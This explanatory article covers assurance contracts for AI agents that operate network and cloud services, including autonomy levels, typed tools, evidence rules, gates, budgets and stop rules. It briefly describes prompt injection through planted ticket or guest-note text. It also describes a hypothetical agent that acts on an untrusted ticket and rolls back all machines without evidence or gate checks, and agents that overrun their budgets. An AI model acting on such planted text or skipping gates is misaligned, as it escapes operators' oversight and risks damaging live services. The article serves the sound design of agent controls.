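# Assurance contracts for AI operations agents: stating and checking what an agent must satisfy at each level of autonomy

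## What an assurance contract for an operations agent is

An assurance contract is a written set of requirements that an AI agent must satisfy while it operates a network or cloud service with a given amount of authority. The requirements cover the tools the agent may use, the evidence it must gather, the checks its actions must pass, how it undoes a change, the time and money it may spend, and the risk it may take. Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues proposed the idea in this form in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), after surveying research on language models in network operations (NetOps) and AI-supported IT operations (AIOps). They wanted to know whether the safeguards around such agents increase with the authority companies give them.

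### A slow service after a deployment

The running example is an ordinary incident in which a company deploys a new version of a service, and soon afterwards response times exceed the company's service-level objective, its numerical target for how the service should perform. Suppose the service is an online shop's checkout, and the objective is to answer 99 of every 100 requests within 300 milliseconds. Version 212 went live at 14:00, and an alert fired at 14:12. The new version is the obvious thing to suspect, but a database may have stalled at the same moment, or traffic may have surged. In most companies the engineer on call would have to find the cause and perhaps restore version 211, but in this example an agent tries first.

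An operations agent is an AI system built on a language model that uses tools to diagnose or change running networks, servers or services. The model only produces text, so it acts by writing a tool call, which gives the name of a tool and its arguments, and ordinary software then executes the call. The result comes back as text, which the model reads before choosing its next step. Some tools only read data (a log search), some draft changes (a proposed configuration edit), and some act on the live system (a restart, a rollback to an earlier version).

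The trace is the ordered record of these calls and their results. With $c_i$ for the $i$-th call and $y_i$ for its result, a run of $n$ calls leaves the trace

$$\sigma = ((c_1, y_1), \dots, (c_n, y_n)).$$

(Engineers also use "trace" for the path of a single user request through many services, which is a different thing.) An invented trace for the checkout incident might look like this:

| Step | Tool call | Result |
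|---|---|---|
| 1 | List deployments to checkout in the last two hours | Version 212, live since 14:00 on 18 of 20 machines |
| 2 | Compare response times by version | 99th percentile: 640 ms on version 212, 210 ms on version 211 |
| 3 | Query database response times | No change since noon |
| 4 | Draft a rollback to version 211 | Change request with a plan for undoing it |
| 5 | Submit the draft to the change check | Allowed |
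| 6 | Roll back one machine and wait five minutes | 99th percentile there falls to 215 ms |
| 7 | Roll back the other 17 | Objective met again at 14:41 |

Steps 2 and 3 provide most of the evidence for the diagnosis. Two machines still run the old version with the same traffic and database, and they are fast.

### From program proofs to contracts

The practice of stating what must hold before and after a program runs is much older than language models. Hoare's *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969) introduced a notation for it, $P\{Q\}R$, which later writers call a Hoare triple. It means that if the precondition $P$ is true before the program $Q$ starts, the postcondition $R$ will be true when $Q$ finishes. In *How can we reason about software?*, Leroy (2021) counts Hoare's paper among the three that started the field, with Alan Turing's of 1949 and Robert Floyd's of 1967.

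Take a pool of $n$ servers and a one-line program that removes one of them, $n := n - 1$. The operator wants at least two servers left at the end. The right triple is

$$n \ge 3 \;\{\,n := n - 1\,\}\; n \ge 2.$$

Hoare's rule for assignments gives the precondition mechanically, by working backwards from the wanted result. If the wanted result is $n \ge 2$ and the program assigns $n - 1$ to $n$, the rule replaces $n$ in the result with $n - 1$. This gives $n - 1 \ge 2$, or $n \ge 3$. A second rule lets us chain programs together when the first program's result is the second program's precondition. Running them in sequence from a state that meets the first program's precondition then leads to the second program's result.

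The triple guarantees something only about runs that finish, which matters for agents. Hoare's example divides $x$ by $y$ through repeated subtraction, and he proves that at the end $x$ equals the remainder plus $y$ times the quotient, with the remainder smaller than $y$. He imposes no precondition, so $y$ can be 0, in which case the loop subtracts zero forever. The theorem still holds because there is no end state to contradict it. Similarly, an agent that keeps issuing queries during an outage and never finishes would not violate a contract that constrained only its final state, but it would violate one that also set a budget.

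*Fifty years of Hoare's Logic* (Apt and Olderog, 2019) reports that Hoare's original article dealt with a small class of programs, and that he soon extended the method to local variables and recursive procedures. Bertrand Meyer, the designer of the programming language Eiffel, introduced the word "contract". *Applying "Design by Contract"* (Meyer, 1992) treats the precondition and the postcondition as duties that the client (the code that calls a routine) and the supplier (the routine) owe each other. Meyer's example is a courier in Paris. The customer must hand over a package of at most 5 kilograms, with no dimension above 2 metres, and pay 100 francs. The courier must then deliver it within four hours, but owes nothing if the package is oversized.

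This division of duties also determines who is at fault. In Meyer's scheme, a broken precondition is a bug in the caller, and a broken postcondition is a bug in the routine. He also ruled out hidden clauses, so a caller who meets the written conditions doesn't have to meet any others.

Engineers who build large systems from separately built components generalised the pattern into assume-guarantee contracts, in which each component guarantees a behaviour provided that its surroundings meet a stated assumption. For example, the checkout rollback tool can guarantee a return to version 211 within two minutes only on the assumption that the company still stores a working copy of it.

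An agent's contract has the same form as a program's, but it has to be checked differently. Hoare assumed that a program's text determines, in principle, everything the program will do. At present nobody can deduce a language model's next query from its weights, so the requirements have to be checked against the trace of what the agent did rather than proved in advance.

Meyer's rule against hidden clauses also assumes that the parties are honest. He argued against checking the same condition twice because redundant checks add code, and more code brings more faults. But an operations agent reads tickets, old instructions and log lines, and an outsider may have written some of them. Text planted there can steer the model, an attack known as prompt injection. Bilal and colleagues therefore want an independent check on every action that changes the system, regardless of what the agent has already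 verified. Meyer's objection still has some force, since each added check is more software that can be wrong.

### The five parts

Bilal and colleagues write the contract as a tuple,

$$C_k = (T_k, R_k, G_k, U_k, B_k),$$

where $k$ numbers the autonomy level, the amount of authority the agent holds. They call a level a "rung". An agent that may only search logs has a different contract from one that may restart servers, even if the same model drives both. The parts are:

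- $T_k$, the tools: which calls the agent may make, sorted into those that read, those that draft and those that change the live system.
- $R_k$, the required evidence: what the agent must have collected before it draws a conclusion or acts, such as the comparison of the two versions in step 2.
- $G_k$, the gates: checks outside the model that allow or refuse an action before it takes effect.
- $U_k$, the rollout, rollback and audit duties: how a change spreads in stages, what triggers its reversal, and what record stays behind.
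- $B_k$, the budgets: limits on tool use, time, uncertainty and the risk of a harmful action.

Bilal and colleagues propose the tuple as a template for reporting and design, and do not claim that every part has been validated at every level. Before anyone can report that an agent satisfied $C_k$, someone has to fill in the template by deciding what evidence is required, which program serves as the gate, what units the budgets use, and how long to keep watching after a change.

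### Satisfaction belongs to the trace

The notation $\sigma \models C_k$ means that the trace $\sigma$ satisfies the contract. Bilal and colleagues set four conditions for this: the trace contains the mandated evidence, it stays within the budgets, every executed action passed its gate, and the rollout, rollback and audit followed the agreed procedure. Their formula leaves the tool list implicit. A working version would also need a condition that every call in $\sigma$ comes from $T_k$. Otherwise, an agent could violate the tool list, which is the first part of the contract, and still meet all four conditions.

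Under this definition, an agent can be right and still fail. Suppose a second agent, on the same afternoon, opens a ticket in which a colleague has written that version 212 broke checkout again, and rolls back all 18 machines in a single call. The objective is met again at 14:20, 21 minutes sooner than in the first run. Both agents correctly blamed version 212 and restored the service. The second trace still fails because it contains no comparison between versions, no gate decision and no trial on a single machine. If the database had been at fault, the same actions would have replaced a healthy version on 18 machines and left the shop as slow as before.

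One can fairly object that a contract has the wrong priorities if the faster run fails it, since 21 minutes of a broken checkout cost real money. Part of the answer is that the contract is meant for evaluating a way of working across many incidents, most of which will have less obvious causes. But the objection does apply to contracts that are too demanding. Bilal and colleagues list as an open problem how to choose evidence, gates and budgets so that a contract is achievable but not trivial to satisfy. The agent keeps refusing to act if the clauses are too strict, and executes changes it should have left alone if they are too loose.

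A trace can also satisfy the contract when the agent doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the log store is down and the agent cannot make the comparison that $R_k$ requires. It stops, reports what is missing and hands over to the engineer. The agent has met its obligations, because the evidence is due only before it gives a conclusion or acts, and it did neither. Bilal and colleagues count knowing when to stop as part of the argument that a system is safe.

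### Neighbouring documents

The word "contract" invites confusion with several other things. A legal agreement binds persons or companies that a court can hold to it. An agent is no such party, and Bilal and colleagues leave responsibility with the owner of the deployment, who chose the authority, the gates, the monitoring and the means of recovery. (Economists use "assurance contract" for something unrelated, a pledge toward a public good that binds only if enough other people pledge too.)

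A service-level agreement is closer to daily operations. A provider promises customers a result, such as checkout being available 99.9 per cent of the month, and often offers a refund if it falls short. The customer doesn't care how the provider achieves the result. The second agent above helped the shop keep such a promise, but the same call broke the agent's assurance contract.

A team can write in the prompt, the text that instructs the model, that the agent must always try a rollback on one machine first, and the model may comply nearly every time. But other text also influences the model, including anything an attacker has put into a ticket. Bilal and colleagues consider defences that rely only on prompting fragile, and they want the line between reasoning and acting to be enforceable. In the checkout case, enforcement means that the deployment software rejects a call naming 18 machines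 if no trial has preceded it, whatever led the model to make the call.

An agent card is a published description of an agent's tools, its limits and the approvals it needs. It can list every duty in the contract but, as Bilal and colleagues point out, it does not enforce any of them. A contract that exists only on paper does not enforce them either, but each of its clauses should correspond to a permission setting, a gate or a check on the trace that prevents a breach or records it. An access-control policy determines which operations an account may perform, and it can supply part of $T_k$. A safety case argues that a whole system is acceptably safe, and it can cite traces that satisfied $C_k$ as evidence.

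### Who needs one

The team that grants access needs the contract before the agent runs. Without written conditions, the team has to decide whether to let the agent access the checkout machines based on how good the agent looked in a demonstration.

The on-call engineer needs it during the incident, often within a minute or two and while half asleep. When the agent asks for approval at step 5, the engineer should see the proposed change, the checks it has passed, the trial plan, and the conditions for undoing the change, with pointers to the evidence in the trace. When the agent gives up, the engineer has to take over and needs to know which explanation the agent was pursuing, what remains uncertain, what the agent has already changed, and what is safe to do next.

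The auditor comes weeks later, when version 213 has replaced the other two and people no longer remember the afternoon well. They have to establish which policy was in force, what the agent read, proposed and executed, and which check allowed the rollback. Bilal and colleagues include all of these in their minimum audit record. They also ask for protection against tampering, because if the log could be edited, the auditor would have to take the company's word for what happened.

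## Choosing the autonomy level the contract covers

A team must choose the autonomy level $k$ before it can write any clause of $C_k$. The authority a company gives an agent can differ greatly from the agent's abilities. A model that could repair the checkout unaided may have permission only to search logs, while a much weaker one may hold administrator credentials that someone granted in haste. Test results can inform the choice of level, but they don't determine it.

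There are also several autonomy scales to choose from. Bilal and colleagues classify agents by the tools they may use. Other scales are based on what the user still has to do or on the conditions in which the agent runs, and telecom operators have their own numbered levels. The same action can fall at quite different levels depending on the scale.

### Four levels of authority

Bilal and colleagues distinguish four levels, each with more authority than the one before:

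- A read-only copilot searches, summarises and suggests queries. During the checkout incident it might find the deployment record for version 212 and suggest comparing the two versions.
- An analyst runs the comparison itself. It can also use diagnostic tools, such as a map of which services depend on which, and it reports the likeliest cause with the evidence for it.
- A planner-executor with limited write access drafts changes and applies some of them through a short list of approved tools. The agent that rolled back one machine and then 17 more was working at this level.
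- A closed-loop controller runs continuously. It detects a fault, diagnoses it, repairs it and checks the recovery, all within a narrow range of permitted actions.

Behind the levels is the division of the tool list into tools that read, propose and execute,

$$T_k = T_k^{\text{read}} \cup T_k^{\text{propose}} \cup T_k^{\text{execute}}.$$

The propose set includes tools that write reports, plans and configuration edits. Dividing tools only into those that read and those that write would group the drafted rollback in step 4 of the checkout trace with the actual rollback in step 6, even though the draft changed nothing a customer could notice.

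The main threshold is the first execute permission, the point at which $T_k^{\text{execute}}$ is no longer empty. Until then, a wrong diagnosis can harm the shop only if a person believes it and acts on it, and that person can first look at the two fast machines, ask a colleague or wait. Once the agent can execute actions, a wrong diagnosis or an instruction that an attacker has hidden in a ticket can lead it to restart servers within seconds. Bilal and colleagues therefore treat independent checks, staged rollout, rollback and audit, which are optional at lower levels, as binding from this point on.

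They derive this rule from the tool sets and don't present it as a measurement. Reading can do harm too. A query over a month of logs may slow an already struggling database, and a tired engineer may roll back a healthy version because of a confident but wrong report. In the second case, though, the engineer still has to make the change and pass whatever checks the company applies to engineers.

The ladder's main threshold, whether an agent can carry out changes, falls within the third level instead of between two levels. Of the five evaluated systems that Bilal and colleagues classify at that level, four carried out changes and one only drafted them. Two teams could both report a planner-executor when only one had given its agent the power to change anything. A contract at this level should therefore state whether the execute set is empty.

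### Other ways to draw the levels

A list of an agent's tools doesn't show how closely anyone supervises it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, defines autonomy as the extent to which developers designed an agent to run without its user's involvement. It names five levels after the role left to the user. An operator makes the plan and asks the agent for help. A collaborator shares the planning and the work, and can take over the agent's part at any time. A consultant gives advice while the agent leads. The agent contacts an approver only when it can't continue alone, for instance because it needs a password or a signature for a consequential action. An observer can read the activity log and press an emergency stop.

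The essay treats tools separately, as agency. An agent that runs all day unsupervised with only a calculator has a lot of autonomy but little agency. An operations agent can be similar. InfoQ (2026) quotes a description of AWS DevOps Agent, Amazon's operations agent, as "an autonomous teammate" because it starts investigating when an alert fires, without a person prompting it. That is autonomy in the essay's sense, but a buyer can't tell from it whether the agent may restart a server.

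Autonomy levels based on the user's role depend on how the user behaves. An engineer who approves every request without reading it is in practice an observer, and the essay lists this kind of rubber-stamping among its open questions. The essay also proposes a test that infers an agent's level from how much help it needs. An evaluator first runs the agent without help, then adds help in rounds until the agent reaches a set score. Under this test, an agent that stopped because it lacked permission could be assigned the same level as one that stopped because it didn't know how to proceed.

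Both scales would also give the checkout agent the same level on a quiet Tuesday and on the busiest shopping day of the year. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make the level depend on circumstances. They start from a concept used in automated driving, the operational design domain, which is the set of conditions in which a system is certified to operate. For example, a car may be certified for motorways in daylight but not for a mountain road in snow.

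The domain is a subset $\mathcal{W}_{\text{ODD}}$ of $\mathcal{W}$, the set of all world states the agent could meet, and the certified guarantees apply only inside it. Five things define the subset: the physical layout, what the sensors can perceive, the context (time of day, who is present, which areas are closed), the rules on who may authorise what, and social constraints such as privacy. Bensalem and colleagues' example is a robot that visits residents and brings them water, so a cloud team has to adapt these five things to its own system. For the checkout, the sensors would be the metrics and logs, and the context might include a sale or a ban on changes before a holiday.

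Inside the domain, an autonomy envelope determines how much freedom the agent has:

$$\mathcal{E}(\hat{w}) = (L, \Pi, H).$$

Here $\hat{w}$ is the current estimate of the state, $L$ the autonomy level, $\Pi$ the set of permitted actions and tools, and $H$ the longest the agent may continue before a checkpoint. The robot must not enter one room because of a clinical procedure and must drive slowly through a badly lit corridor. When conditions get worse, the envelope has to shrink. When the agent is no longer inside the domain, it falls back to a restricted plan or a person takes over.

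The scheme depends on an accurate estimate $\hat{w}$. If the metrics have stopped arriving and the dashboard still shows the last healthy values, the agent will appear to be inside its domain even if it isn't. The envelope also doesn't supply a scale for $L$, so it can only supplement the other definitions. Bensalem and colleagues support the design with an argument and illustrative numbers, but have not tried it on a running service.

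Telecom operators divide up the work task by task. TM Forum's *Level 4 industry blueprint* (2024) and 3GPP's *Framework approach for evaluating autonomous network levels* both use six levels. (TM Forum is an industry association, and 3GPP writes the standards for mobile networks.) Each level assigns five kinds of task to people, to the system or to both:

| Level | Execution | Awareness | Analysis | Decision | Intent handling |
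|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | People | People | People | People | People |
| 1 | Both | Both | People | People | People |
| 2 | System | Both | Both | People | People |
| 3 | System | System | Both | Both | People |
| 4 | System | System | System | System | Both |
| 5 | System | System | System | System | System |

3GPP's *Concepts and background* defines intent handling as translating an operator's or customer's goal into detailed operations and then evaluating whether the network has met it. The International Telecommunication Union's *Framework for evaluating intelligence levels of future networks including IMT-2020* provides a parallel method for rating how intelligent a network is.

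In the telecom table, execution is the first task to become fully automatic, at Level 2, and decisions follow at Level 4. On the ladder of Bilal and colleagues, an agent reads and diagnoses long before it may execute anything. Each order suits the software its designers had in mind. The lower telecom levels describe systems that follow fixed rules, so execution is the easy part. A language model can make sense of tickets and logs, but nobody can fully predict what it will do next. Because the telecom table automates execution first, it has no separate row for an agent that does all the diagnosis and leaves every change to people.

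The telecom levels apply to a scenario, which TM Forum defines as one kind of operation in one part of the network, such as managing faults in the radio access network. The operations team is still involved at Level 4, as Telecoms Tech News points out. People help set the goals, and at every level 3GPP gives human-reviewed decisions priority over the system's own. In TM Forum's Level 4 target for fault management, some automatic repairs still need manual review.

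### One feature flag on four scales

A feature flag is a switch in running software that turns a piece of code on or off without a new deployment. Bilal and colleagues give a feature-flag rollback as an example of a fix for a service that slowed down after a deployment. Suppose the agent has found that version 212 is slow only because of a new discount calculation behind such a flag. The agent can leave it to the engineer to turn the flag off, ask before turning it off, or turn it off without asking.

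| Arrangement | By tools | By user's role | By conditions | Telecom level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent drafts the change, engineer turns the flag off | Planner-executor without execute permission | Collaborator | $\Pi$ must include drafting | No matching row |
| Agent asks, engineer approves, agent turns the flag off | Planner-executor | Approver | $\Pi$ includes the flag, with a checkpoint just before the change | 3 |
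| Agent turns the flag off, engineer reads about it later | Closed-loop controller, if it also detects the fault and checks the recovery | Observer, or approver if the engineer exempted flags in advance | $\Pi$ includes the flag, with a checkpoint after the change | 3 or 4 |

The double verdict at the bottom right comes from the fault management rules in 3GPP's *Generic autonomous network level*. At Level 3, the system may choose a repair by itself for certain faults, under control information that people have specified. At Level 4, it also writes that control information itself in certain scenarios.

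Between the first arrangement and the second, the agent gains the power to change the shop but stays on the same level of the ladder. Between the second and the third, the company removes the only person who could have stopped the change, yet a telecom assessor might record Level 3 for both. The user's role separates all three arrangements, but the approver's level would be the same whether the agent was switching off a discount or rebuilding the customer database. Only the envelope accounts for a loss of metrics, which would rule out the third arrangement even if the agent itself hadn't changed.

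"Level 4" by itself can mean an agent that asks for approval, a network that makes its own decisions, or a closed-loop controller, so a buyer who hears it from a vendor should ask which one the vendor means.

The best starting point for a contract is which tools the agent may use, because software can enforce that limit, unlike a requirement that an engineer pay attention. The contract should also record who must approve an action and under what conditions the permission lapses.

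### Why one agent may hold several levels

An agent may handle a dozen kinds of change in a month, and some are much easier to undo than others. Turning a feature flag off or back on takes a second, but a change to the structure of the customer database may be impossible to reverse. A single autonomy level for every change would either let the agent alter the database with too little oversight or require an engineer to approve every flag change, even at night.

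Bilal and colleagues suggest scoring each proposed change $\Delta$:

$$\text{Risk}(\Delta) = \alpha\,\text{Blast}(\Delta) + \beta\,\text{Novelty}(\Delta) + \gamma\,(1 - \text{Coverage}(\Delta)).$$

Blast estimates how much the change could affect, novelty estimates how far it departs from changes known to be safe, and coverage estimates how well existing tests exercise the parts it touches. The agent may execute the change only if it passes the other checks and its score is at most $\theta_k$, the limit for that level. As an illustration, suppose each quantity runs from 0 to 1, the weights are 0.5 for blast, 0.2 for novelty and 0.3 for one minus coverage, and the limit is 0.3. A flag change with blast 0.1, novelty 0.1 and coverage 0.9 scores 0.10 and passes. A database change with blast 0.9, novelty 0.5 and coverage 0.4 scores 0.73, so it goes to a person.

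The score depends heavily on the weights, which nobody has calibrated for the shop. Because the terms are added together, good tests can offset the risk of a very wide change. If the weight on blast were 0.25, a familiar and fully tested change to every server would score 0.25 and pass. A separate cap on the number of affected users, which Bilal and colleagues propose for cloud services, would prevent this.

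Microsoft's *Set autonomy boundaries and human control points* similarly advises matching autonomy to how reversible an action is, how far its effects reach and what regulators require, though it gives no formula. Microsoft's own operations agent, Azure SRE Agent, can operate at several levels of autonomy at once. In review mode it proposes a change and waits for an engineer to approve or deny it, and in autonomous mode it acts and reports afterwards. Customers choose the mode for each trigger and scheduled task, and can't set it for the agent as a whole. In Microsoft's examples, the agent asks before restarting a production service but restarts a staging service (a copy used for testing) on its own.

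Microsoft's *Run Modes* separates the agent's mode, which determines whether it has to ask before acting, from its permissions, which determine whether it can reach a resource. An assurance contract separates gates from tools in much the same way. Microsoft also blocks delete commands outright.

Choosing a mode for each trigger is still coarse, because one alert may lead to a harmless restart or a much larger change, and both would run in the mode the customer chose for that alert. The checkout team could be more precise by choosing a mode for each action. Its agent might be allowed to read everything about the service, draft any change, and turn off listed flags after approval, but not to change the database structure.

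### How much evidence exists at each level

The evidence thins out as authority grows. Bilal and colleagues drew on 185 records, most of them peer-reviewed papers. Only 28 directly evaluate language models on network or IT operations, and of these only 13 test an operational system. The other 15 are eight benchmarks, four frameworks or models and three safety evaluations. The 13 systems break down as follows:

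| Level | Systems | Production or operational case | Controlled setting | Early live prototype |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only copilot | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Analyst | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Planner-executor | 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Closed-loop controller | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Six of the eight systems that only read and diagnose had evidence from production, compared with one of the five that could draft or apply changes. None of those five was tested on the whole sequence of proposal, independent check, execution and rollback, and none of the 13 systems showed broad closed-loop control.

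The table is incomplete because companies describe some of their internal agents only in engineering reports, or not at all. Bilal and colleagues didn't have two people classify the records independently, so we don't know how often readers would disagree about a system's level. They also consider the numbers too small and too mixed to support claims about how common anything is.

Telecom appears more advanced, but its figures cover network automation in general, much of which may not involve a language model. According to a report by IBM, a vendor, 6 per cent of communications providers operate highly autonomous networks today, and 22 per cent are projected to be at Level 4 within three years.

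Commercial products have meanwhile gained authority. AWS released DevOps Agent in public preview on 2 December 2025 and made it generally available on 31 March 2026. The agent needs only propose tools to produce the mitigation plans that AWS describes, which include steps to resolve an incident, validate the result and revert the change. By late August 2026 it could also execute changes. In Classmethod's *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*, a tester approved a repair to a network route and the agent carried it out. Every write needed its own approval, and the service blocked a firewall change that was not on its list of supported actions.

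In 2025 Microsoft stressed that by default its agent changed nothing in a customer's cloud without explicit human approval. It now advises customers to move to autonomous mode once they are confident in a pattern of actions. An agent that restarts a service on an alert and then confirms that memory use is normal comes close to closed-loop control for that one action. Customers can learn from the product manual what the agent is allowed to do, but not how often the restart was the right remedy or how often the agent noticed when it wasn't.

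## Writing the clauses for each level

Once the team has chosen a level, it has to fill in the five parts of $C_k$. A good clause is specific enough that two engineers reading the same trace will agree on whether the agent complied. For example, "compare response times on both versions over at least 1,000 requests each" is better than "investigate thoroughly before acting", because engineers can look up the number of requests in the trace but could disagree about what counts as thorough.

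In the examples, the checkout receives 2,000 requests a minute, spread evenly over its 20 machines. The limits for the checkout are illustrative throughout.

### Tools

The tools part lists every tool the agent may call and the arguments each one accepts. A typed tool is a named function whose declared arguments each accept only certain values. For example, the checkout team might offer `roll_back(version, machines)`, where the version must be one of the last three releases and the machines must belong to the checkout. The usual alternative is a shell, a program engineers use to type commands to an operating system. An agent with a shell can also roll back the checkout, but it may be able to delete the logs or copy the customer database too, and the tool list would show a single entry for all these actions.

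Bilal and colleagues recommend typed, versioned tools with a limited scope, and advise against broad shell access as the default. This restriction can reduce performance. *Is Bash All You Need?* (Mak, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) tested two models on 174 tasks at a simulated software company and 480 tasks from banking, consulting and corporate law. Agents with only a shell scored 21.8 to 24.5 percentage points higher than agents with only typed tools on the first set, and 4.8 to 7.4 points higher on the second. The shell-only agents also used fewer tokens.

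Part of the gap may come from the quality of the typed tools. The software-company benchmark had no typed tools for language models, so the researchers wrote 60, and a better set might have scored higher. The tasks were also office work and coding, so they are weak evidence about running a live service. Mak and colleagues favour the shell only where a company can isolate whatever the agent runs. Where security or compliance requires a fixed catalogue, they suggest letting the model write short programs that can call only the catalogue's tools. These programs used fewer tokens than separate typed calls but scored below the shell.

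A shell also makes the trace harder to check. In the shell-only runs at the simulated company, the median call contained four commands, and 94 per cent of calls combined commands through pipes, loops and similar devices. Each such call is a single entry in $\sigma$, so a gate would have to work out what a small program will do before allowing it. A reasonable compromise for the checkout is to give the agent a shell for analysing an isolated copy of the logs, and typed tools for everything that touches the live service. If the team lets the model write programs over the catalogue, the gate should check every call inside a program, and the trace should record each one separately.

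Typed tools can still be too broad. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) applies least privilege, the rule that a program should hold no more authority than its task requires, at five points. For the checkout agent, they translate into these questions:

- Which tools can the agent see at all?
- Does the current step need this tool?
- Which version and which machines may the call name?
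- How much of the result reaches the model, and does it include customer names?
- If the agent starts a sub-agent to search the logs, does the sub-agent also receive the rollback tool?

The arguments deserve the most attention. *The Stochastic Deputy* (2026) describes a test in which an agent works for one hotel and a tool server holds the only database credentials. Three of the five families tested also had a shell, which was not treated as a variable at first but turned out to be one. The narrow version of the tool has no argument for choosing a hotel, so the agent can't request another hotel's figures even if a planted guest note has persuaded it to try. The checkout team can do the same with `roll_back` by leaving out any argument for the service, so that the agent can't roll back the payment system, whatever it has read.

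The team must also decide when each tool becomes available. According to *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025), an agent typically has access to all its tools, whether or not the task needs them. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) treats the visible tools as standing authority and would expose a high-risk tool only when the task needs it and someone has authorised it. For the checkout, the tool server could hide `roll_back` until the trace contains a comparison of the two versions. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) adds that after a failure, an agent should retry at the same level of privilege before moving to a stronger tool. If a log search times out, for example, the agent should search again rather than switch to an administrator's account. The paper puts this rule in the prompt and trains models to follow it, but a tool server can enforce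 it by keeping the stronger tool locked until two retries have failed.

Timeouts cause another problem when a call changes something. If `roll_back` times out, the agent doesn't know whether the rollback happened. It can safely repeat "set these machines to version 211", but repeating "go back one version" would install version 210 if the first call had succeeded. The clause should therefore require tools whose calls specify the resulting state.

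A team can use its own records to check whether a tools clause is too broad or too narrow. The agent probably doesn't need a tool it hasn't used in three months, and the list of allowed tools is too narrow if engineers keep granting exceptions at night. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends measuring false denials and the burden on users as well as the attacks prevented.

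### Evidence

For each piece of required evidence, the contract should give its source, its maximum age and how far the agent may rely on it. Bilal and colleagues sort operational records into trust classes:

| Class | Examples | Use in the checkout incident |
|---|---|---|
| Authoritative | Written policy, signed configuration, ownership records | Can establish which version should be running |
| Advisory | Runbooks (written instructions for handling incidents), tickets, reviews of past incidents | Can suggest where to look |
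| Untrusted | Chat, outside documents, log text that users can influence | Can suggest a hypothesis, but can't justify a change without an independent check |

They class measurements from the running system as mixed, because monitoring may miss part of the system or sample it unevenly. The agent can compare metrics, logs and request traces, and investigate further if they disagree. Even when all three agree, they may be wrong because they depend on the same faulty clock or collector.

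Evidence also goes out of date at different rates. An ownership record may be good for months, but a response time from ten minutes ago can be badly out of date during an outage. The planner-executor's contract might require every metric used to justify a change to be less than two minutes old when the gate approves or rejects it. If the agent compared the versions at 14:15 and asked to act at 14:25, it would have to run the comparison again.

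The contract should also require a test that could have refuted the diagnosis. Without one, an agent can appear thorough by attaching ten graphs of slow responses to the claim that version 212 is at fault, even though all ten would look the same if the database had stalled. Comparing versions can distinguish the two causes, because the two machines on version 211 should be fast if version 212 is at fault and slow if the database is. By 14:13 those two machines have answered about 2,600 requests since the deployment, enough for a useful comparison. Bilal and colleagues propose at least one such test before any change with a wide effect, and want the agent to keep competing explanations open until then.

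The clause can take a fixed form: the leading explanation, one rival, a measurement that would differ between them, and the result. An auditor can check that all four are present. It is harder to check whether the rival was serious, so for common incidents the team may prefer to name the rivals itself. For a slow checkout, the rivals would be a database problem and a surge in traffic.

The clause should require results, because a database query that timed out still leaves an entry in $\sigma$, and a carelessly written clause would count it. Such a clause would also count a query for the wrong hour, which runs without error but returns irrelevant data. The contract should therefore specify the service, the time range and the smallest acceptable sample.

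### Budgets and stop rules

Bilal and colleagues divide the budget into four parts, $B = (B^{\text{tool}}, B^{\text{tok}}, B^{\text{time}}, B^{\text{risk}})$. They cover tool calls, tokens, time and the risk of a harmful action. The first three are running totals:

$$\sum_i c(c_i) \le B^{\text{tool}}, \qquad \sum_i \ell_i \le B^{\text{tok}}, \qquad \sum_i \Delta t_i \le B^{\text{time}},$$

where $c(c_i)$ is the cost of the $i$-th call, $\ell_i$ the number of tokens it uses and $\Delta t_i$ the time it takes. Calls can have different costs, so a search over a month of logs might count as five.

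*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) develops this part of the contract furthest. It begins with a report of two agents that asked each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a $47,000 bill. The paper's contract has seven parts: inputs, outputs, skills, resource limits, a time limit, success criteria and conditions for termination. The contract ends when the agent fulfils it, when the agent violates it by using up a resource, when time runs out, or when it is terminated from outside. The sample limits are 100,000 tokens, 50 calls to outside services, 10 rounds, 300 seconds of computing and $5.

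A team can enforce such limits in two ways. Soft enforcement puts the remaining budget in the prompt and relies on the model to stay within it, which models often fail to do when the budget is tight. Hard enforcement uses a program outside the model that adds up consumption after each action and halts the agent when it reaches the limit. Even this program can't prevent every overrun, because the token count for a model call is available only after the call has finished. In one of Ye and Tan's trials, an agent with a limit of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the program halted it. If the checkout team needs a true maximum, it should cap the length of each model response and halt the agent early enough to leave room for one more call of that size.

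In their main experiment, pairs of agents wrote and reviewed code for 70 programming problems. With a budget of 50,000 tokens and at most three rounds, they used 3,461 tokens on average, 90 per cent fewer than the 34,606 they used with no token limit and up to six rounds. They solved 52.9 per cent of the problems with the budget and 60.0 per cent without it. This difference of five problems was not statistically significant, but a sample this small can't rule out a real loss. The prompts and the number of rounds changed along with the token budget, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the reduction in tokens.

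The contract also has to state whether an agent that reaches a limit has violated it. Ye and Tan treat using up the budget before succeeding as a violation, but under Bilal and colleagues' definition, an agent that stops at its limit and hands over can still satisfy the contract. Bilal and colleagues' definition suits operations better, because an agent has less reason to stop if stopping counts as failure. Ye and Tan's rules also allow consumption up to and including the budget but declare a violation once consumption equals it, so an agent that uses exactly its budget both complies and doesn't. A clause such as "At most 12 read calls, and the tool server refuses the thirteenth" avoids this contradiction.

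If the agent delegates work, its sub-agents should all share one budget. Otherwise three sub-agents with 12 calls each could put three times the intended load on a database that is already under strain. Ye and Tan require the sub-agents' shares to add up to no more than the parent's budget, typically with 10 to 15 per cent held in reserve. They recorded no breach of this limit in 50 trials.

The risk budget works differently. Bilal and colleagues define it as a limit $\epsilon$ on the probability that an action $a$ violates the policy $\Pi$ or the invariants $\mathcal{I}$:

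$$\Pr(V_{\Pi,\mathcal{I}}(a, \sigma) = 1) \le \epsilon.$$

Here $V$ equals 1 if there is a violation. The team has to estimate this probability from trials on a stated set of incidents, with an independent way of recognising violations. A model output reporting 99 per cent confidence is not a substitute for these trials.

Each budget needs a stop rule, and some stop rules don't depend on consumption. Bilal and colleagues list missing evidence, a failed gate, repeated contradictory observations, a fault that the agent can't diagnose, and any request beyond its level. They also point out that their sample procedure updates the counters only when the agent carries out a step of its plan, so an agent that keeps producing empty plans could run forever. A clock outside the agent's loop prevents this.

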